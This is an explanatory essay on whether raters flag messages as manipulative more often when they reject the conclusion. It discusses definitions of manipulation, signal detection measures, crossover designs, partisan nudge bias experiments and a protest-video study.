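# Whether raters see manipulation more readily when they disagree with the conclusion

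## The question and how it can be tested

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning instead of informing it. Researchers and AI companies often show people an advert, a news report or a chatbot's answer and ask whether it is manipulative. AI companies use some of the replies to train and test their models. These raters, who may be paid annotators or members of the public filling in a survey, usually have their own opinions on the subject of the message. The question is whether they see manipulation more readily in messages whose conclusions they reject.

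In a constructed example, a city is about to vote on letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. A leaflet in favour reads: "Imagine your daughter doesn't come home tonight. A camera could have recognised the man who followed her. Vote yes." A leaflet against reads: "Imagine your daughter doesn't come home tonight. A camera mistook her for a thief, and the police are holding her. Vote no." Both leaflets open with the same sentence and play on the same fear, and neither gives any figures. A person who objects to frightening parents into a vote should presumably object to both, but people on each side may well complain mostly about the other side's leaflet.

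A rater's stance is their own position on the issue. A message is congenial to a rater who accepts its conclusion and uncongenial to one who rejects it. The stance gap is the difference between how often opponents and supporters of a conclusion call the same message manipulative. If 50% of the cameras' opponents and 20% of their supporters call the pro-camera leaflet manipulative, the gap is 30 percentage points. It is harder to say whether such a gap amounts to bias, and the answer depends partly on what manipulation is.

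### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups most proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A rater's own views can influence how they apply any of these definitions.

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers things like hypnosis and subliminal advertising (if they worked as well as people imagine), but hardly any real leaflets. If it includes any influence other than rational argument, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulative. The obvious repair is to accept that emotions can be part of good reasoning, but then somebody has to decide which emotional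 appeals are fair, which the definition was supposed to settle. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, gives the example of a video that shows the horrors of factory farming with almost no narration. It works on the viewer's feelings, but it also seems to give the viewer real moral reasons. Someone who thinks factory farming is perfectly acceptable will probably not agree that it gives such reasons.

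Google DeepMind's researchers use a definition from this family. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing someone by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", and they look for eight specific cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning
- making people doubt their surroundings
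- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A checklist helps, since a rater who follows it strictly would flag both leaflets for appealing to fear. But the rater still needs a view of the facts to call a promise or an emergency false.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something minor. This makes the rater's stance on the issue matter almost by definition. A guilt trip counts as manipulation because the guilt is undeserved, but according to the encyclopedia entry, making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they plan to do is seriously immoral. Some theorists define a faulty state by what the influencer believes, so the rater has to guess whether the leaflet's writer was sincere. Others define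 it by what is really false or unwarranted, so the rater can rely only on their own opinion of the issue.

Pressure, meaning nagging, peer pressure or emotional blackmail short of force, seems the easiest of these to judge neutrally because the target can usually see it, but one reader may take "your neighbours will never forgive you" as a threat and another as a fair warning. Some philosophers doubt that any definition works and treat manipulation as a loose cluster of features, none of them necessary or sufficient. If they are right, two careful raters could weigh the same features differently without either being wrong.

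Intent is a problem for most of these definitions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains that a definition of AI manipulation that includes intent requires a way to measure it, but one that omits intent risks being far too broad. Raters can't measure intent from a leaflet or a chatbot's answer, so they have to infer it.

Omissions are just as hard to judge. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that would make Bob more hesitant, but she leaves them out because she thinks he would be wrong to be swayed by them. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant. Breakey argues that she has still manipulated Bob, but this verdict depends on details that an onlooker may not know. Breakey's verdict changes if Anna simply ran out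 of time, if she left the facts out to avoid a red herring and not to win, or if Bob had good reason to expect one-sidedness, as he would from a politician or a salesperson. By that reasoning, the same omission is worse in a chatbot's answer than in a campaign leaflet, because the user has less reason to expect it.

Omissions may also create stance gaps for a fairly innocent reason, since people tend to know the evidence for their own side. An opponent of the cameras can probably name what the leaflet in favour left out, while a supporter may not notice anything missing. The opponent is then more likely to flag the leaflet, and may well be right to do so.

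There is little research on how ordinary people use the word "manipulation". In *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Dekker (2024) described a fictitious campaign to 100 Dutch respondents. The campaign urged owners of solar panels to do their laundry while the sun shines, as their neighbours do, and the description explained that it relied on people's tendency to copy others like themselves. Respondents rated how manipulative the campaign was, and also how deceptive and covert it was, how far it bypassed logic and avoided facts, and how little its makers cared about giving people reasons.

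Only the bypassing of rationality clearly predicted the label, with a correlation of 0.415 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Trickery and covertness correlated weakly with the label, at 0.207 and 0.224, and neither was a significant predictor when Dekker analysed all the features together. The thesis also lists the makers' indifference as a determinant, but that effect was not significant at the usual cut-off (p = 0.071) and indifference alone had a slightly negative correlation with the label, so it is safer to leave it out.

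In Dekker's data, climate sceptics saw more bypassing of reason and more trickery in the campaign than other respondents did, but they were no more likely to call it manipulative (a correlation of −0.024). People who thought the campaign unwise, unhelpful or undesirable were no more likely to do so either (−0.140, not significant). This is weak evidence against a stance gap, because Dekker used a convenience sample in which 42% were aged 18 to 24, everyone judged the same rather mild campaign, and Dekker had to drop another 52 people who couldn't correctly say who had run it. With only 100 respondents, a true correlation between about −0.22 and 0.17 would be compatible with the figure for climate sceptics.

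### Four explanations of a stance gap

Suppose a larger study did find that people flag uncongenial messages more often. At least four things could be going on.

Outside the laboratory, the two sides' messages aren't matched, so they may really differ in how manipulative they are. If one side's campaign is more dishonest, its opponents will correctly flag a larger share of the messages they disagree with than of those they agree with.

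Raters who apply the same standard may still reach different judgments because they hold different factual beliefs. A rater who has read that the cameras often pick out the wrong person will find the story of the arrested daughter a fair warning, while one who believes such errors almost never happen will find it scaremongering.

Raters may want to reject the conclusion, and calling a leaflet manipulative lets them dismiss it without answering it. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when the wish to reach a particular conclusion influences how a person reasons. One sign of this would be that a rater, once convinced that the cameras do make frequent errors, still calls the leaflet manipulative but gives a different reason.

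Alternatively, raters may apply a lower threshold to messages they disagree with. They notice the fear appeal in both leaflets and think it equally strong, but call only the leaflet they disagree with manipulative. This describes how they reach the verdict more than why. Their threshold could be lower because they want to reject the conclusion, because they honestly believe the other side's campaigners usually cheat, or because they worry that missing this piece of manipulation would lead to a harmful vote.

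A raw difference between two groups does not show which explanation is right. Suppose opponents of police cameras flag 50% of the pro-camera leaflets they receive as manipulative, and supporters flag 20% of theirs. The two groups may have received different leaflets. Even if everyone read the same leaflet, the difference could come from beliefs, motives or thresholds. Opponents of the cameras may also be more likely to call things manipulative in general.

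A crossover design removes some of these. The researcher holds the tactic fixed, swaps the cause it serves, and shows both versions to raters from both sides. The figures below are invented to show how the design works.

| | Supporters of the cameras who flag it | Opponents of the cameras who flag it | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet in favour | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Leaflet against | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

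In both rows, the side that rejects the conclusion flags the leaflet more. But the cameras' opponents also flag more overall, 42.5% on average compared with 32.5% for supporters. This 10-point difference widens the gap on the leaflet in favour and narrows the gap on the leaflet against, so averaging the two gaps cancels it and leaves 20 points. The leaflet against the cameras also draws slightly more flags in total, perhaps because it is a bit worse, but that raises the figures for both groups equally and does not change the average gap. This all assumes that the effects add together, which may not hold in real data. A researcher who had tested only the leaflet in favour would have reported a gap of 30 points, 10 more than stance accounts for.

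Factual beliefs are harder to control for, because swapping the cause nearly always changes some facts too. A girl followed home and a girl wrongly arrested are different events, and people can reasonably disagree about how likely each is. Researchers can measure raters' beliefs beforehand or choose tactics with little factual content, which is one reason to study nudges (small changes in how someone presents a choice). Psychologists still argue over how much of such a gap in ratings prior beliefs can explain, including in experiments on how people judge arguments.

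### Telling sharper judgement from a lower threshold

Signal detection theory is a well-established tool for studying thresholds. It began in the study of perception, with tasks such as hearing a faint tone, and psychologists now apply it to many kinds of yes-or-no judgement on uncertain evidence. Applied to manipulation, the theory assumes that every message gives the rater some impression of how manipulative it is. Manipulative messages give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some innocent messages seem more manipulative than some manipulative ones. The rater sets a threshold and flags any message whose impression exceeds it. A flag on a manipulative message is a hit, and a flag on an innocent one is a false alarm.

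Two numbers then describe a rater. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average feeling that manipulative messages produce and the average that innocent ones produce, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). A d′ of zero means the rater can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the bar relative to the neutral point midway between the two averages. A negative c means the rater leans towards "yes", and a positive c means the rater leans towards "no" (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

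Simple accuracy scores mix up how well people can tell two kinds of item apart with how readily they say "yes". Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the other says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. The first gets 84% of answers right and the second 74%, but d′, which measures how well they tell old faces from new, is about 2 for both. The second person scores lower because they say "old" more freely. Wixted adds that a test needs both kinds of item, because someone who says "old" to every old face might have a perfect memory or none. Likewise, a study that shows raters only manipulative messages can't distinguish raters who detect manipulation well from raters who flag everything.

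The formulas follow from the picture. Put the average innocent message at 0 on the scale and the average manipulative one at d′, and assume that both kinds spread out in the familiar bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Write z(p) for the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a proportion p, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the bar stands at k, the share of innocent messages above it is the false-alarm rate, which gives k = −z(false alarms). The share of manipulative messages above it is the hit rate, which gives k = d′ − z(hits). Setting the two equal gives

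d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

The neutral point is at d′/2, and subtracting it from k gives

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 messages are manipulative by an agreed standard. Raters who accept the messages' conclusion flag 60% of the manipulative messages and 10% of the rest, while raters who reject it flag 81% and 25%.

| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
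|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the conclusion | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Reject the conclusion | 81% | 25% | 0.88 | −0.67 | 1.55 | −0.10 |

The groups are about equally able to tell manipulative messages from innocent ones, but raters who disagree need less evidence to flag a message. Their c is −0.10, compared with 0.51 for the other group. If they had flagged 81% of the manipulative messages and still only 10% of the rest, their d′ would be about 2.2, and disagreement would have gone with better judgement. If they had flagged 60% and 25%, their d′ would be about 0.9, and disagreement would have gone with worse judgement.

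The bias in the actual result has a benefit as well as a harm, because raters who reject the conclusion catch more manipulation but also flag more innocent messages. On average, the raters who accept the conclusion flag 35 messages, 30 of them manipulative, while those who reject it flag 53, of which 40.5 are manipulative. The 18 extra flags therefore include 10.5 manipulative messages and 7.5 innocent ones. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on what happens to a flagged message. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that radiologists, once they understood the problem, learned to go through all their X-rays with a low bar and then re-examine the positive ones with a high bar. Raters who dislike a conclusion might do well as that kind of first screen, but they'd be a poor choice if every flag led straight to a penalty.

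Researchers can separate d′ from c cleanly only if the distributions are bell curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers can't test either assumption, so researchers need graded ratings to test them.

Research on news headlines offers real cases of the same pattern. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, participants judged 80 headlines as true or false. Twenty true and twenty false headlines favoured Democrats, and the same numbers favoured Republicans. Every headline that suited one party's supporters therefore went against the other's, and the researchers knew the right answer for each. Using a similar measure of ideological fit, *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that people were readier to call a headline true when it suited their ideology (an effect of 0.21, with a plausible range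 of 0.16 to 0.26). Their ability to tell true from false did not credibly change (−0.08, with a range of −0.19 to 0.02). *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* tested statements by politicians and found that people were readier to believe those that suited them (an effect of about 0.66) but only slightly better at telling which of them were true (about 0.08).

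None of this establishes a motive. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a programme of such research and treats the preference for congenial claims as separate from the ability to tell true from false and from a general readiness to believe things. According to PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility study suggests*, Gawronski attributes that preference to overconfidence and a failure to recognise the limits of one's own knowledge, which is different from wanting a claim to be false. All these studies asked about truth rather than manipulation, and a true message can still be manipulative, as Anna's was.

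### When there is no agreed standard

A researcher can look up whether a headline is true, but in practice it is often unclear who could determine whether a message is manipulative. In the constructed example, 50 of the 100 messages were manipulative by assumption.

Datasets of manipulative dialogue usually label conversations by majority vote. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) used the majority label from five college students for each conversation. Their agreement was 0.429, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) reports 0.52 for another dataset and warns that annotators may be confident in their own judgements even when they disagree. Both figures count as moderate agreement, which is adequate for some purposes but makes the labels a shaky standard for measuring another rater's errors.

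In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), annotators compared ordinary AI responses with ones that the researchers had provoked into being manipulative, and they picked the provoked response as the more manipulative in 72% of ratings. Two annotators who each picked it 72% of the time, regardless of the item, would agree in about 60% of cases (0.72² + 0.28²), and the real annotators agreed in 59%. As a group, they could tell which kind of response was more manipulative, but their answers gave almost no consistent information about any single item.

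Using expert raters doesn't solve the problem either. Akbulut and colleagues found their eight cues with an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear-cut examples that university professors had labelled, but it matched ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time on borderline cases. When experts labelled a small sample of the borderline cases, their agreement was 0.15 with the LLM judge and −0.046 with the laypeople, again on a scale where 0 is chance, so the professors and the public agreed no more often than chance would predict.

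A majority vote has another problem when the study is about stance. If most voters share a position, the answer key will reflect it, and raters who hold the opposing position will seem to have poor judgement when they merely disagree. The makeup of the rater pool therefore matters a great deal, both in these studies and when companies train models on raters' choices.

Researchers can try to avoid relying on the vote by producing the manipulation themselves, such as by instructing a model to manipulate. This helps, but the instruction doesn't guarantee manipulation. When Akbulut and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative cues, their LLM judge found any in only 30.3% of its responses. When they gave the model a hidden goal without telling it to use the cues, the judge still found some in 8.8%. An answer key based on the instructions alone would mislabel many messages. A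 crossover design can measure a stance gap without a key, but it can't show how much of the gap is real manipulation that the other side missed.

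## Judging the same tactic when it serves opposed causes

When David Cameron's Conservative-led government began using behavioural science in the UK, most complaints came from the left. The Guardian warned in a headline that "Brits' minds will be controlled without us knowing it". When Barack Obama's administration set up a unit to do the same in the United States, most complaints came from the right, and a Fox News commentator called it "propaganda and mind control".

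Both governments were using nudges, such as signing people up for a pension unless they opt out. The two units worked in different countries on different policies, so the complaints alone prove little. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) start from this contrast and test it in four experiments. These experiments come closer than any other published work to a crossover test of the word "manipulative". They use the term "partisan nudge bias" for the tendency to judge a general technique by the politics of the example used to illustrate it.

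### Five nudges and four causes

For their first study the researchers hired American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 462 of them. Each participant read about five nudges:

- automatic enrolment, where people are in a programme unless they opt out
- prompts to make a concrete plan
- messages that stress what people stand to lose
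- public commitments to do something
- information about what other people do

An example of the nudge in use followed each description. Two examples served liberal causes: food stamps for people on low incomes and school classes on safe sex. Two served conservative causes: tax breaks on capital gains for high earners and school classes on intelligent design (the view that living things show the work of a designer). A fifth example mentioned no cause and served as a control.

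A computer randomly paired nudges with examples so that each participant saw every nudge and every example once. One participant might read about telling high earners how many others claim a tax break, while another might read about telling poor families how many others claim food stamps.

The study is unusually strict because the researchers then asked participants to put the example aside and judge the nudge as a general approach to public policy, reminding them that governments could use it "across a wide range of policies beyond the illustration above". A rater who followed the instruction would rate automatic enrolment the same whether the example involved food stamps or tax breaks.

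Participants answered six questions on five-point scales: how much they supported general use of the nudge, how much they opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. The researchers averaged the six answers into one index, with higher numbers meaning more approval.

Raters let the example affect their judgment of the nudge. According to the fitted model, people who called themselves very liberal rated a nudge 0.62 standard deviations higher when it came with a liberal cause than when it came with a conservative one. Very conservative people rated it 0.26 standard deviations higher when it came with a conservative cause. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.62 would lift an average rating above about 73% of the others, and a shift of 0.26 would lift it above about 60%. The pattern went in the predicted direction for all five nudges.

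Because everyone saw examples of both kinds, the researchers could also compare each person's ratings of the two. They subtracted each participant's average rating of nudges with liberal causes from their average for nudges with conservative causes, then correlated the difference with how conservative the person was. The correlation was 0.24, which is fairly weak, since politics accounts for only about 6% of the variation in these differences (0.24 squared). But the differences are noisy, because no one saw the same nudge with two causes. A participant who disliked public commitments and happened to see them with food stamps would look a little more conservative than they were.

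When the example was generic, with no cause attached, participants' politics did not correlate with their ratings (a correlation of 0.00), and they generally rated the nudges above the midpoint of the scale. So the result can't come from conservatives or liberals simply disliking nudges.

### What the interaction term measures

The test of partisan nudge bias is one coefficient in a regression, a formula that predicts each rating from several things at once:

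rating = α + β₁·politics + β₂·nudge + β₃·cause + β₄·(politics × cause)

Politics runs from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Cause is 0 for a liberal example and 1 for a conservative one. β₂ is a set of terms, one for each nudge, that allows for some nudges being more popular than others. β₁ is the effect of being one step more conservative when the example is liberal. β₃ is not very useful on its own because it describes a rater whose politics score is zero, which is below the bottom of the scale.

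The last term is the interaction. Swapping a liberal example for a conservative one changes the predicted rating by

β₃ + β₄·politics.

If β₄ were zero, the swap would have the same effect on raters of all political views. A positive β₄ means that the more conservative the rater, the more the swap improves the rater's view of the nudge. The estimate was positive, as the researchers predicted, and a result at least this strong would occur less than 0.1% of the time if β₄ were zero (p < 0.001).

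In the published estimates, switching from liberal to conservative examples changes the rating by −0.62 for a very liberal rater and by +0.26 for a very conservative one. That is a difference of 0.88 over six steps, so β₄ is about 0.15 standard deviations per step. For a moderate, at 4 on the scale, the formula gives −0.18, so moderates also liked the nudges somewhat better with liberal examples.

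The regression therefore shows that the bias exists and roughly how big it is, but not which side has more of it. The 0.62 for liberals is more than twice the 0.26 at the other end of the scale, but the participants as a group, who were on average 32 years old and two thirds men, may simply have preferred food stamps and safe-sex classes to tax breaks for the rich and intelligent design. With that common tilt of 0.18 removed, both ends must show the same bias, 0.44, because the model fits a straight line, which has the same slope throughout.

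The 0.44 figure is also the average stance gap between the two ends of the scale, but it is measured in standard deviations of the index instead of percentage points. As with the two leaflets about police cameras, averaging over both causes cancels out any tendency of one side to rate nudges more harshly overall.

### Bush or Obama

Food stamps and tax breaks differ in many ways besides their politics, so the second study kept the nudge and the policy the same and changed only the name of the president. Participants read about the Pension Protection Act, a 2006 law that encouraged companies to enrol employees in retirement savings plans automatically and let them opt out. Some participants read that the Bush administration had enforced the law, others that the Obama administration had, and a control group read only that "lawmakers" had. Both administrations did enforce it, so the researchers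 did not have to deceive anyone.

Liberals approved of automatic enrolment more when Obama's name was on it, and conservatives approved more when Bush's was. The estimated bias was 0.51 standard deviations for very liberal people and 0.60 for very conservative ones. In the control group, political leaning again did not reliably correlate with the ratings (r = −0.06), although with 120 people the true correlation could be between about −0.24 and 0.12.

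The statistical evidence here is thin. The p-value is 0.05, right at the usual cut-off, and that result excludes 73 people who said they already knew of the law. With them included, it rises to 0.12. The researchers had a decent reason to exclude them, since somebody who knows of the law may also know that both presidents enforced it. Among the 73, the president's name made no reliable difference (p = 0.66). That might mean people who know a subject rely less on the sponsor, but the group is far too small to establish it.

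### Officials and mayors

Tannenbaum and his co-authors also tested whether policymakers do any better. They surveyed 107 senior state and local government officials who had signed up for an executive course at Harvard's Kennedy School. About three quarters had authority to affect policy directly. The officials judged automatic enrolment after reading an example about either food stamps or capital gains tax breaks. In the fourth study, 48 city mayors at a conference filled in a one-page survey in return for a copy of the book *Nudge*. Their example was automatic enrolment of high-school students in classes on either safe sex or intelligent design.

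| Study | Raters | What changed | Bias, very liberal | Bias, very conservative | Average | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 462 US adults | Cause | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.44 | < 0.001 |
| 2 | 355 US adults | President | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 107 officials | Cause | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 48 mayors | Cause | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.079 |

The bias is in standard deviations of the approval index, and the averages are simple means of the two columns before them.

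The figure for the mayors in this table is probably too high, even if the bias is real, because with 48 people only a very large effect could come near statistical significance. Politicians are professional partisans and might well be twice as biased as the public, but this table doesn't establish that.

The p-values for the officials and mayors have another problem. Because these samples were small, the researchers randomly reassigned the two examples among the participants 10,000 times and counted how often chance alone produced an interaction as strong as the real one. The method is sensible, but they describe the resulting p-values as one-tailed, meaning that they counted only results in the direction they had predicted. If the published figures are one-tailed, the more usual two-tailed values would be about twice as large, or roughly 0.03 for the officials and 0.16 for the mayors.

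The first study is strong, the third is reasonable, and the other two are not convincing on their own, but all four point in the same direction. None of them seems to have a published replication, though the result would be easy to check.

The closest replication is Transparent Replications' *Report #4*, which repeated two different studies of attitudes to reminders and similar nudges. All five findings held up. People supported such nudges less when the purpose was to stop defendants from missing court dates than when it was to prevent other missed appointments. This confirms that approval of a nudge depends on its purpose, though the finding is not about the raters' politics. Some of the difference may have a fairly innocent explanation, because people thought that defendants who miss court are more likely to do so on purpose, and reminders don't help much when people haven't forgotten.

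### Answering an easier question

Tannenbaum and colleagues propose that raters fail to ignore the example, even just after reading an instruction to do so, because of attribute substitution. In this idea, taken from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. Most people have never thought about the hard question of whether governments should use default options in general, but they can easily say whether they like food stamps. On this account, raters consult their feeling about food stamps and report it as a view about defaults.

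To check, the researchers asked participants at the end of each survey what they thought of the cause or president in their example. Across the four studies, these opinions correlated at 0.29 with ratings of the nudge. The first study also measured libertarianism, for example by asking how far participants agreed that governments shouldn't protect people from their own choices. Libertarians rated nudges lower even when no cause was attached (−0.22), so some people object to nudges on principle. But when participants had a concrete example, their opinion of the cause predicted their ratings about three times as strongly as their libertarianism did (0.30 against −0.10).

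These correlations fit attribute substitution, but they would also fit several other explanations. One is motivated reasoning, in which a rater calls a food stamp programme's methods unethical because they want to discredit the programme. That rater's opinion of food stamps would predict the rating just as well. Attribute substitution doesn't require this motive, only that the rater is confused about which question they are answering.

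A third possibility is that raters learn something relevant from the example. Suppose a rater knows only that officials use automatic enrolment to get teenagers into classes on intelligent design. If the rater thinks those classes teach falsehoods, they could reasonably worry about what else officials might do with the technique. Similarly, in the second study, people who distrust a president have some reason to distrust the tools his administration likes. The reminder that governments could use the nudge for many policies weakens this reading but doesn't rule it out, since anyone judging a tool "in general" still has to imagine who will use it.

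Researchers could separate confusion from motive by asking raters what they think of food stamps before asking about automatic enrolment. Raters who had merely mixed up the two questions should then find it easier to keep them apart, while those who wanted to damage the programme would have no reason to change their answer. In these studies the question about the cause came last, which may also have inflated the correlations slightly, because someone who has just criticised a nudge might feel obliged to show less enthusiasm for its purpose too.

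### How much of this is about manipulation

"Manipulative" was one of six questions, and the paper reports results for the average of all six. This is the biggest limit on what these studies can show about manipulation. Two of the other questions are about support and opposition, so an effect of politics there is unsurprising. The other five questions could have produced a clear bias in the average even if politics had no effect on ratings of manipulativeness.

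The six answers were correlated. In the first study, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was between 0.87 and 0.89. For six questions, this implies an average correlation of about 0.55 between any two. People who opposed a nudge therefore probably tended to call it manipulative as well, but with a correlation of that size, the "manipulative" ratings could still have shifted much less than the other five.

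Dekker's Dutch survey about solar panels and laundry is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Respondents who thought the campaign unwise or undesirable were no more likely to call it manipulative. If Americans use the word in the same way, they can disapprove of a campaign without calling it manipulative, and an index that averages the two ratings would hide the difference. But the Dutch campaign was hardly controversial, and no political party was behind it.

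The survey for the mayors is more relevant because half of its index concerned improper influence. Its four questions covered support, opposition, coercion and manipulation. However, this study had the fewest participants.

Popular accounts omit this problem. Chicago Booth's *Your Politics Are Showing*, a summary from the business school where Tannenbaum was then working, says that conservatives were more likely to criticise Obama's default "as manipulative". That may be true, but the published result is for the index. The researchers have put their raw data online, so anyone could run the analysis for "manipulative" alone.

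The participants read a neutral description of a technique that a government might use on other people, whereas a rater who reads a campaign leaflet or a chatbot's answer sees a message that is trying to influence them. Being the target could make the stance gap larger, because unwelcome persuasion is annoying, or smaller, because the rater would have actual wording to look at.

### Taking the politics out

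In the two studies with a control condition, the bias disappeared when the description contained no partisan cue. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers leave such cues out when they can. They admit that this is often impractical, since anyone discussing a bill in Congress soon learns who sponsored it.

Removing the cause is even harder when raters are judging messages. A researcher can describe automatic enrolment without saying what people are enrolling in, but a leaflet against police cameras makes little sense if it doesn't mention the cameras. Removing the cause may also remove information the rater needs, because on the trickery account, whether a frightening story is manipulative depends on whether the fear is justified.

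Another suggestion is to show people examples from across the political spectrum, so that they see the same tactic used for causes they like and causes they don't. This might well make their answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. In experiments on free speech, people who judged two mirror-image cases in a row followed their politics on the first and then kept their second answer in line with it. Those who first excused a speaker on their own side were then lenient with the other side, and those who first condemned an opponent were then stricter with their own side, so the order of the cases strongly affected the verdicts. The urge to be consistent was much weaker for speech that most people regard as extreme.

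In a crossover design, where each rater sees both versions of the same leaflet, many will notice and match their answers, which will shrink the measured stance gap. Showing each rater only one version avoids this but needs more people. The first nudge study falls between these two designs. Participants saw liberal and conservative examples in one sitting, but never with the same nudge, so they had little chance to notice an inconsistency.

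The researchers also propose agreeing on general criteria, such as whether a nudge is transparent, before looking at any particular policy. They cite a House of Lords committee that drew up such criteria in 2011. The idea is sensible, but they did not test it. A criterion like transparency helps only if both sides can agree which nudges are transparent, and research on a street protest suggests that even simpler facts can be hard to agree on.

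### One protest, two stories

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *They Saw a Protest*, used a video of a demonstration to test whether stance changed what raters thought had physically happened. That would be more worrying than if stance changed only whether they approved of a policy tool, which is a matter of opinion.

About 200 American adults watched the video as jurors in a lawsuit that the protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their protest. The police said the protesters had threatened bystanders and kept them from entering a building. The protesters said they had only chanted and argued. The jurors had to decide which account the video supported. The law, as quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, prohibited intentionally "interfering with, obstructing, intimidating, or threatening" people who want to enter or leave.

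Half of the jurors were told that the protesters opposed abortion and were standing outside an abortion clinic. The other half were told that the protesters were outside a campus recruitment centre and opposed "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then kept openly gay people out of the US military. Both groups watched the same footage, except for edits made to fit each story.

Such a video was difficult to make because people who protest against abortion tend to look very different from people who protest against the military. The Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"* recounts how the researchers got lucky in 2009, when the Westboro Baptist Church, a group notorious for picketing against gay people, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew a crowd of counterdemonstrators. The team took 90 minutes of footage and cut together scenes that could pass for either protest.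 They then tested the video on a group of judges and lawyers to check that viewers would believe whichever story they heard.

The researchers sorted the jurors into four groups using two scales of cultural outlook. One scale runs from hierarchical (respectful of traditional rank and authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should look after its members). A post by the Cultural Cognition Project points out that a single left-right scale would have missed part of the pattern, because the jurors split along two lines. Hierarchical communitarians disagreed with egalitarian individualists, and hierarchical individualists disagreed with egalitarian communitarians.

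Jurors answered questions about particular events on the tape, for example whether protesters screamed in pedestrians' faces. These are the shares who said that the protesters were blocking pedestrians:

| Outlook | Abortion clinic | Recruitment centre | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | +35 points |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | −31 points |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | +21 points |
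| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | −21 points |

The top two rows look like a typical stance gap. At the clinic, egalitarian individualists were 37 points more likely than hierarchical communitarians to see blocking. The gap reversed at the recruitment centre, where hierarchical communitarians were 29 points more likely to see it. The average gap is 33 points.

The bottom two rows show why running both versions is useful. At the recruitment centre, hierarchical individualists were 48 points more likely than egalitarian communitarians to see blocking. At the clinic they were still 6 points more likely to see it, even though egalitarian communitarians judged this protest more harshly than the other. Hierarchical individualists were apparently readier to see blocking whatever the cause. Averaging the two gaps (48 and −6) removes that readiness and leaves 21 points, less than half the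 gap at the recruitment centre alone.

These percentages are imprecise. If the jurors split evenly, each one is based on about 25 people and has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. The reversal in the top two rows is too large to attribute to chance, but the size of any single change is a rough estimate. Some of the paper's wording is also stronger than the numbers support. It says that egalitarian individualists "overwhelmingly dismissed" the claim of blocking at the recruitment centre, but 45% of them had accepted it.

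The researchers grouped jurors by general outlook, not by their opinion of abortion or of gay soldiers. Some hierarchical communitarians presumably support abortion rights, and counting them as supporters of the clinic protesters would make the gap between jurors who agreed with the protesters and those who disagreed look smaller than it is.

### Seeing or saying

The protest study shows, as the nudge studies can't, that stance affected reports of fact as well as approval, even though the jurors had just watched the video they were describing. The Cultural Cognition Project, the Yale research group behind the study, treats the result as motivated reasoning that extends to perception. The study's title refers to *They Saw a Game*, a 1950s study in which students from two colleges watched a film of a football match between them and disagreed about the referee's calls.

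But the jurors' answers may not match what they saw. If a protester stands near a door and a pedestrian has to walk around, two jurors may notice exactly the same thing but disagree about whether to call it "blocking" because they have different thresholds for the word. Some jurors may also have known what was on the tape and given the answer that helped their side. The study can't separate these possibilities from a real difference in perception, and with a single video and no agreed answer, it can't show which group of jurors was closer to the truth.

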